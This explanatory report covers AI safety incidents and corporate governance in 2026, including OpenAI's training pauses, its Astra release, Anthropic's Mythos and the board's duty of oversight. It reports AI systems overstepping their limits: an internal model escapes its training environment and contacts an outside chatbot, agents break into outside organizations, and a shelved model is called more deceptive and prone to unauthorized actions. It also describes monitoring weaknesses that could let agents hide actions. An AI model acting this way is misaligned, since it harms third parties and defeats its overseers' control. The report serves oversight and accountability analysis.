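The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

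OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). It restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for longer, initially giving them to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining requests, roughly one in twelve.

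The restrictions also have a drawback for security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. A limited release protects the public best if the approved users include the people who maintain the most important software.

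### A second escape and a shelved model

On September 20 another internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

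In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were back on the internet. Its monitoring was much better by September, but OpenAI still took several times as long to stop the run as the August procedure allowed.

The second pause was broader than the first, covering training, evaluations and the use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume after it had confirmed its repairs and finished further attempts to break its own defenses. It would start a new training run rather than resume training the model that escaped.

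On September 28, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

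That day OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, which is also used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI describes a full safety case as something to work toward.

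OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the escape. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had directed teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and had fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI announced this three weeks later, by which time it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents.

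In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models now train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Stopping that quickly would have shortened the September incident considerably, but only if someone had given the instruction or the automatic stop had worked.

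GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month, as Mowshowitz notes in "AI #195" (November 2026). Customers therefore waited at most about two months past the planned release date of GPT-6.1.

### What slowing down cost

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it watches. That percentage applies only to the monitored work, although Constantin describes it as a fifth of the machine. If a developer monitored half of its computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. The amount added also varies a great deal between tasks.

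Investigating the July incident was much cheaper. Experts told Forlini that the computing for it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

The cost of the pauses is harder to estimate. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total, so outsiders have to work from its financial accounts. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on foreign reports, puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion. At that rate, two weeks of revenue is about $1.03 billion.

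This overstates the sales lost in the August pause. OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT and its other products, and stopped only some of the training for unreleased models. Altman said the company still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

It is more realistic to assume that the pause would delay some future sales by two weeks. OpenAI's revenue rose by $1 billion between the first and second quarters. If it kept growing at that rate but two weeks late, OpenAI would earn about $150 million less each quarter (2/13 of $1 billion, because a quarter has 13 weeks), or around $600 million less over a year. This estimate still assumes that all of OpenAI's growth depended on the paused training.

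A pause also wastes money on idle computers and staff. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $12.3 billion, so it spent about $19 billion in total, or $2.9 billion every two weeks. If a tenth of that spending achieved nothing during the pause, OpenAI wasted nearly $300 million.

These figures leave out the loss of market position, which could be the largest cost. Customers who switch to a rival during a delay may never come back. If OpenAI permanently lost 4% of its revenue this way, it would lose over $1 billion a year at its second-quarter rate. But if customers waited for the next model, it might lose almost nothing. A board would need data on departing customers to tell the difference, and even then it could not be sure the delay was why they left.

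### How investors and rivals responded

OpenAI was under pressure to catch up with Anthropic when it announced the August pause. Some shareholders were disappointed with OpenAI's 18% revenue growth over the quarter, 刘 reports, because Anthropic was growing much faster and had taken in more than $11.5 billion. The quarter ended before the Hugging Face break-in, so they were not reacting to the pause. But the pressure to catch up gave OpenAI more to lose by slowing down, and a stronger motive to find a respectable explanation for any delay.

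刘 wrote that competitors were still accelerating and asked whether a developer in this position would really delay models over risks nobody had fully measured. Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Altman's later support for Amodei's call to slow down helped prompt the antitrust lawsuit, but it does not show that Anthropic matched OpenAI's pause.

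Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI for working with his company after the break-in, but later told Fortune that closely watching agents' activity logs was "101 of agent monitoring". His remark implies that OpenAI's expensive new safeguards partly made up for neglecting a basic precaution.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic called the program Project Glasswing and offered participants up to $100 million of free use.

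Anthropic limited the release of Mythos on the grounds that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It wanted defenders to repair important systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Unlike a pause, a limited release let defenders immediately use the model's dangerous ability to reduce the danger.

Soon after the program began, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that one new version fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model on a simulated attack on a company's network that no earlier model had completed. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

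Restricting Mythos to the announced users proved difficult. Bloomberg reported later in April that a small group had been using the model without permission through an outside contractor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

Some critics thought that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to get attention, or that it lacked the computing power to offer such an expensive model to everyone. Altman called Anthropic's message "fear-based marketing". Less than five months later, OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities on much the same grounds, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted the resemblance. Altman may have changed his mind once his own company had such a model, or he may still have thought Anthropic's publicity excessive. Semafor also reported that regulators had scrutinized Mythos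 and that the Pentagon had just affirmed its ban on the model.

The restrictions on customers did not protect outsiders from Anthropic's own testing. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during security tests. ABC News notes that Anthropic's models already had internet access, whereas OpenAI's had escaped from a closed test. The harm to outsiders was similar in kind, and neither company could have prevented it by choosing its customers more carefully.

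### Telling prudence from a convenient excuse

A company could announce a safety pause when its new model has merely disappointed its engineers. According to 刘, some online commenters raised this possibility after OpenAI's August announcement, and others dismissed the pause as marketing. Outsiders can test such an announcement by asking whether the company published its threshold for pausing beforehand, whether it gave up anything substantial by pausing, whether anyone else checked its account, and whether it stated conditions for resuming.

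A published threshold makes it harder for a company to choose a criterion that fits a decision it has already made. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Forlini reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. The August restrictions on Astra followed from that commitment.

But *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, just as one of its models approached the highest threshold. It said that a document written mostly in 2023 no longer fits its newest systems. This is plausible, since the framework did not prevent the July break-in. Outsiders can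 judge the rewrite by whether the new thresholds are stricter.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra passes less clearly, because "didn't quite meet the bar" gives outsiders no figure to check. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos did not follow from a published threshold. The company wrote in the accompanying technical report that its safety framework had not required the restriction. Anthropic did more than it had promised, but the framework would have allowed it to lift the restriction the next day.

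A sacrifice is evidence of caution mainly when the company had no other reason to make it. OpenAI gave up training time in August, and its release of Astra 16 days after announcing the pause suggests that it was not hiding a failed model in that case. Outsiders know much less about the large training run for later versions that it had put on hold. With GPT-6.1, safety and commercial motives are difficult to separate, because an agent that exceeds its authority is also hard to sell.

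Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos but gained publicity and closer ties with some of the world's largest companies. If it lacked the computing power to serve many more customers, it gave up fewer sales than it appeared to. The security work done with Mythos is better evidence of a serious purpose than the lost sales, because a company that only wanted an excuse to limit the release would not have needed to organize that work.

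Neither company fully passes the test of outside verification. METR and Redwood had real access to OpenAI, but only for six days. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found gaps in OpenAI's disclosures. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, unlike METR's, and for treating a deep problem as a routine one.

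In October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organizations would carry out assessments inside the company, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

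The British tests of Mythos confirmed that the model was unusually capable, which rebuts the claim that Anthropic had invented the danger. The tests could not show whether the danger was Anthropic's main reason for limiting access.

A company that pauses without setting conditions for resuming can end the pause whenever it becomes inconvenient. In August, OpenAI wanted more evidence of good behavior before restarting its largest run, but did not say how much. Its September conditions were more specific. By its own account, OpenAI met them before training resumed, although it also decided for itself when it had done enough testing. Anthropic said it would try out new safeguards on a less capable model before offering models like Mythos widely, without saying how well those safeguards would have to work.

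A developer could make such a promise easier to check by stating what result it needs and who will judge that result. For example, it might promise not to resume until an outside team had spent two weeks trying to get agents out of the training environment and failed. Outsiders would have more reason to believe this promise because the developer would risk a longer pause than it wanted.

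## Setting up a board's oversight of AI risk

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for weeks before the July break-in at Hugging Face, but testing continued. A board's oversight system determines who hears such warnings and how soon. Directors meet only a few times a year and cannot follow a training run, so they mostly oversee by deciding in advance what managers must report and when they must stop and ask the board.

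### Seven steps

The board starts by assigning AI risk to a committee and writing the task into that committee's charter, so that the committee has to put it on its agenda. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* describes three arrangements. Meta's privacy and product compliance committee oversees AI, and Citigroup uses its technology committee. Lockheed Martin's full board keeps the main responsibility and gives parts of it to three committees.

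An AI developer has good reason to create a dedicated safety committee, because a serious accident would come from its main product and an audit committee is busy with the accounts. For companies in general, *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, recommends spreading the work among existing committees. That suits a business that buys AI for dozens of minor uses, but committees can miss problems that don't clearly belong to any of them, so one director should be responsible for overseeing all AI risk.

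The board then states how much risk it accepts. A developer's directors should approve the capability thresholds in the safety framework and every exception to them, because managers close to a launch have a motive to loosen the thresholds or grant exceptions. A customer's directors can instead limit how AI is used. The same blog post suggests green, yellow and red categories, with a named executive accountable for each high-impact system. A bank might let an AI tool draft replies to customers, require a person to approve each loan refusal, and forbid any agent to move money by itself. Numerical limits help where errors are common. If a chatbot answers two million questions a year and gets 0.1% wrong, the directors can decide whether to accept 2,000 wrong answers. For a catastrophe, a developer's directors can use a break-even probability instead.

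Managers also need fixed rules about what to report and how fast. One possible set is:

| Deadline | Developer's board | Business customer's board |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | An agent escapes its test environment or enters an outsider's system | An AI tool exposes customers' data or does something nobody approved |
| Before work continues | A model may have reached a capability threshold | A manager wants to use AI for something the board has forbidden |
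| Within a week | Staff missed or overrode a safety alert | The supplier replaces the model or discloses an incident |
| Every quarter | Near misses, overdue repairs and exceptions to the safety framework | A list of AI uses, with the errors and complaints for each |

Under these rules, OpenAI's directors would have heard about the agents' unauthorized internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. Directors should also ask whether the monitoring works. Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* lists signs that it may not, including an alert rate that stays unexpectedly steady and whistleblower complaints about problems the software never flagged.

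Safety staff need a way to reach directors without going through management. At an AI developer, the head of safety can meet the committee every quarter without other executives present, and the committee can approve that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. Professional standards for internal auditors give boards a similar say over the chief auditor. Few companies that buy AI employ AI safety staff, so their heads of security, compliance and internal audit should have this access, and other employees need a hotline for reporting problems with AI tools.

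Directors also need advice from people who do not depend on management. A board committee at an AI developer can hire its own evaluator, pay from its own budget and insist on seeing the unredacted report. A customer's board needs someone with no stake in selling the product who can test it on the company's own work. Delaware law protects directors who rely on experts in good faith, but Matera warns that directors must be informed and must periodically reconsider that reliance.

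A crisis rehearsal shows whether the arrangements work. A developer could base one on OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September. Directors would find out who can order a manual stop at night, how long it takes and who warns the outsiders affected. A customer could rehearse losing its supplier's model without notice, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June, and see how many days its staff could do the work by hand.

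Finally, the company keeps a record of what directors read, asked and decided, and of what managers did afterward. Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can demand such records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. Since 2025, the law has limited most of these demands to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so a conversation that isn't recorded in them is unlikely to help a director later. The record should include the reasons for each major release if the company develops AI, or the board's reasons for allowing AI to make decisions about people or money if the company is a customer.

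### Three lines of defense

The committee depends on other people to find problems. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) adapts a model that banks use to divide this work. The teams that build and sell the product form the first line and manage the risks they create. Risk, compliance and safety specialists form the second, which sets standards and challenges the builders. Internal audit, the third line, is independent of both and tells the board whether it can trust their work.

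At a developer, engineers would build the closed environment where a model trains. A risk team would decide how secure the environment must be and watch the alerts. Auditors would check whether an alert leads someone to stop a run. OpenAI's September alert worked, but the shutdown failed. An auditor could have found this fault by triggering a false alarm.

Developers' safety researchers don't fit neatly into this scheme because they often design a model's safeguards and then judge whether those safeguards are good enough. Someone else should make that judgment. Schuett argued in a later paper that developers need an internal audit function, which could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledged that the function would slow work down, that senior managers could capture it, and that it would help only if the auditors could recognize poor risk management. Few auditors know how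 to test a frontier model, so a developer would probably have to train some of its own researchers as auditors and keep them out of product work.

Business customers can start more easily because most large listed companies already have internal auditors. The auditors can begin by comparing the official list of AI tools with the tools employees actually use.

The "three lines of defence" model has a mixed history in banking. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" among banks. Adding another line of reviewers achieves little if the builders have all the status and the reviewers can't stop anything.

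### The OpenAI dismissals

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied that it dismissed them over safety or for speaking out. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

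Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that she had this access for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident. They add that Balesni, who was working with other companies to make sure advanced models could still be monitored, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three deny leaking to the press.

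Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have reputations to defend. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient.

Whichever side is right, the case shows a weakness in how safety staff reach the board. The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies the week after they lost their jobs. A committee that wants to hear from safety staff should review any plan to dismiss someone who investigates incidents or works with outside evaluators. Managers who fear a leak could suspend the person's access during the review.

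OpenAI's rules also seem to have been unclear. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was under way. Before an evaluator arrives, a board can insist on a written list of what staff may share and who can approve exceptions. A company that buys AI needs similar rules for employees who report faults to its supplier, because a useful report may contain confidential data.

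The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI's November plan for assessments inside the company includes METR, so that has not happened so far. The researchers also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up, which is harder to check from outside. OpenAI's directors could run an anonymous survey and check whether the number of internal safety reports fell after October.

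### What surveys of boards count

Surveys give very different answers about how many boards oversee AI:

| Source | Sample | Reported board oversight of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | 54% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500, 2025 | 22% |
| ISS-Corporate | Russell 3000, 2025 | 6% |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972 companies worldwide | 40% |

Company size explains part of the difference. If Wenger and ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* counted the same things, 54 of the 110 or so S&P 500 companies with oversight would be in the S&P 100, and only about 14% of the other 400 would have oversight. But size cannot easily explain why Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) found a rate more than six times that of the Russell 3000. The researchers probably used different sources or definitions.

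All these figures measure only what companies disclose. One sentence in an annual proxy statement can be enough to include a company in the 54%, which also omits careful boards that publish nothing. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that companies described policies and committees more often than working controls. Only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems, and 72% reported no assessment of AI's impact.

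Surveys of directors give a closer view of what happens in the boardroom. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* cites a Protiviti and BoardProspects survey in which 26% said their board discussed AI at every meeting, and an EY survey in which two-thirds said their board did not know enough about it. Some of the blog post's writers advise boards for a living, so they have an interest in finding boards unprepared. The surveys also do not show whether the discussions changed any decisions. It would be more useful to know how often a board delayed or refused an AI project, and how long the company's last emergency shutdown took.

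### The duty of oversight

Directors of Delaware companies have a legal duty to set up a system that reports serious risks and to heed what it reports. Roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are Delaware companies, according to Meson, a corporate lawyer. Several leading AI developers, including Anthropic, are also Delaware companies. SpaceX reincorporated in Texas in 2024, so its directors are subject to Texas law.

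The duty takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after employees illegally paid doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained failure to oversee the company, but called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) concerned a bank that had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though the system had failed. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach their oversight duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they consciously ignore the information it produces. Both require bad faith, so the breach is one of loyalty. As Meson explains, a company's charter can protect directors from paying for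 carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim easier to bring. Three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, whose board had no committee or regular process for food safety. The court considered safety "mission critical" for a company that sells only food, and directors could not simply wait for managers to raise it. The case went to trial in February 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called it the first Caremark trial to finish. Bloomberg Law thought the directors would probably win, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court.

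The SolarWinds decision, *Construction Industry Laborers v. Bingle* (2022), is the closest comparison with a rogue AI model. Hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds' software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. The court treated cybersecurity as mission critical but dismissed the suit, because committees had nominal responsibility for it and poor oversight alone is not bad faith. The directors had not broken any law either. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* notes that surviving oversight claims have generally involved violations of law.

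In 2023 a court extended the duty to officers, in a suit accusing McDonald's former head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. Officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upward. An AI developer's head of research or security, or a bank's chief risk officer, could therefore be personally liable for hiding a known danger from the board.

### Boeing in 2021 and 2026

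Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane down.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf. At this stage of the case, the judge, Morgan Zurn, had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. According to *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and no committee's charter mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on finance, and it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX before regulators grounded the plane. A former director had said the board had no tools to oversee safety.

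The shareholders had obtained Boeing's board records before suing. The court inferred that if those records contained no evidence in the directors' favor, none existed (Weil, 2021). Zurn concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach: that the directors had no system for overseeing safety, and that they ignored the warning from the first crash.

The directors settled for $237.5 million without a trial. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing. Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* puts the crashes' cost to the company at about $22.5 billion as of 2020, so the settlement recovered about 1% of that cost.

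In January 2024, a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. By the time of the accident, the board had a safety committee of independent directors, and managers reported on safety at every board meeting, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). The shareholders argued that the directors had ignored many warnings in these reports. Zurn reasoned that accepting this argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. She also found many of the warnings too loosely connected to the missing bolts.

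Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, point out that the board had agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety, which undercut the claim that it had put output first. An AI developer's directors could likewise use a documented decision to delay a model as evidence of good faith. Boeing's new oversight system protected its directors in court but did not prevent the panel from coming off the plane.

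### How far the duty reaches

Directors owe this duty to the company. The families of people killed in a crash cannot use it to claim compensation, and any money shareholders win goes to the company. Directors also have no duty to protect their shareholders' other investments. Kramer Levin describes a 2024 ruling in a suit against Meta that rejected such a duty. A diversified fund therefore has no oversight claim for the damage a developer's accident does to the rest of its portfolio.

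So the duty, much like ordinary liability, gives directors no extra reason to prevent losses beyond what the company is worth. Directors of developers that are public benefit corporations have somewhat broader obligations, because the law requires them to balance profit against a public purpose.

The bad-faith requirement narrows the duty further. A board that reads the safety reports, asks questions and then approves a dangerous but legal release for commercial reasons will probably not be liable. Larkin and colleagues note that directors may use their judgment about business risks but have no discretion to break the law.

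*Marchner v. B. Riley* (2026) may also matter to businesses that buy AI tools. Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, reports that, in the court's view, directors' oversight duty concerns their own company's compliance and does not require them to detect misconduct by third parties. A bank's directors are therefore unlikely to be liable for failing to discover that an AI supplier hid a flaw. They could still be liable if they knew that the bank's own use of the tool was illegal and let it continue.

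As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*), and none appears to have done so since. Shareholders' suits so far allege illegal conduct, as the earlier cases would suggest. One accuses Microsoft's directors of knowingly allowing copyright infringement in AI development (The D&O Diary, 2026). Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, so that case will not settle Delaware law.

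### New laws that give the duty more force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also give staff who assess catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and share those reports with their directors at least quarterly, excluding any director a report accuses. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

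New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. A developer's board needs to set its own deadlines, much shorter than the legal ones.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is more specific about who does what. A developer that signs can meet the code's governance requirements by making a board committee, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing systemic risk. Executives who run research or products manage the risks from that work. An executive with no responsibility for those activities supports and monitors them, and an internal auditor or equivalent provides assurance to the board. This is close to Schuett's three lines. Signatories also promise to provide enough staff, money and computing power for the work and not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns with regulators.

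These rules could matter more through directors' duty of oversight than through fines. SB 53 made it illegal for a developer to ignore its own safety framework, which was previously only a broken promise. Directors who knowingly allow this are now much closer to the kind of bad faith that Delaware courts recognize, though no court has tested this argument. Developers also still write their own frameworks, so a board can reduce its legal exposure by approving a vague one.

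SB 53 protects whistleblowers who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover warnings to private evaluators such as METR, which is relevant to the OpenAI dispute. A board that wants employees to speak frankly to an evaluator has to protect them through company policy.

Customers' legal duties come mainly from the laws that govern their own business. Meson cites a student-loan company that settled with Massachusetts in July 2025 after its AI lending models produced worse results for some racial and immigrant groups. Directors of a lender who know about such a problem and do nothing face more legal risk than directors of an AI developer who ignore a catastrophic danger that no statute covers.

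## Judging a developer's safety evidence from outside

A developer's directors can demand internal records, but investors and customers mostly have to rely on what the company and its evaluators publish. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 alone runs to 186 pages. Readers without technical training can't check the engineering, but they can check whether the company kept its promises and how it handled bad news.

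### What to read, and in what order

The safety framework is the first document to read, because it records what the developer promised before it knew the test results. A strong framework lists the dangers, the tests for each, what the company must do if a model fails, and who decides. A framework is weak if it leaves that decision open. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

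Boards and investors can next check whether a developer's capability thresholds are clear enough that two people with the same test results would agree on whether a model had crossed them. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known biological or chemical weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. When expert teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, none of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but asked what score would have been high enough.

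A numerical threshold for AI speeding up its own development doesn't help much if nobody can measure the speed-up precisely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company judges whether this speed-up is dangerous by looking for a sustained doubling of its own pace that is due to AI. In early November the evaluator METR put the speed-up at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, but this time Mowshowitz disagreed. An estimate this uncertain can't show that the true figure is below 2. A strong framework specifies in advance what happens when an estimate is this close to the threshold.

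Developers usually call the report they publish with a new model a system card. A strong system card repeats the tests from the previous model, includes unfavorable results, and explains what the tests could have missed. A weak one has pages of performance scores and a few vague reassurances about safety. Readers short of time can start with the limitations.

Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report covering several models, including some it has not released. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into numbered claims, so a critic can see which ones matter most. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. If they do, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose those phrases mean 2% and 60%. The chance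 that the models are misaligned in this way and the safeguards fail is then 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. If the first figure were 10%, the chance would be 4%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's ability to detect misalignment. The report also contains a review by Claude, which deserves little weight because Claude is what Anthropic was assessing.

It helps to read the terms of an outside evaluation before its findings. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 without payment, using ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The work covered only the model's ability to do AI research, so it can't confirm Anthropic's results on other dangers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the August report alone.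 Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

It is a good sign when evaluators disclose such terms. But a company's power to veto publication matters even if the company never visibly uses it, because the public does not see the reviews it blocks. A review is weak if it omits the terms, or if the company can use it to advertise that outsiders "tested" the model without explaining what they tested.

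A strong incident report explains how the company found the problem and how hard it looked for others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a case. Anthropic found the missing records while gathering material for METR, and might not have noticed the gap without METR's request. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

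How a developer follows up on an incident also matters. After an incident in its own testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its progress on each and the work that remains. A weak report calls the incident isolated and gives no deadline for repairs. Readers should also trust a company's own count of incidents less when outsiders discover one months later. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions one such case, in which independent researchers found that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May.

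Finally, outsiders can compare the current framework with older versions. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such commitments. Some changes are improvements, since early thresholds were often vague. A strong revision lists what changed and why. Anthropic's August report lists its changes, which include new thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons, but readers still need to check whether the newest model would have crossed the old thresholds. A change is most suspicious when a company makes it quietly, shortly before a launch that the old rule would have delayed.

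### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organizations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

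Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's misalignment as low. It had rated this risk "very low" for its models until the summer's incidents, which it said had made it less certain. The change is to the company's credit, because a rating that never changes after bad news carries little information.

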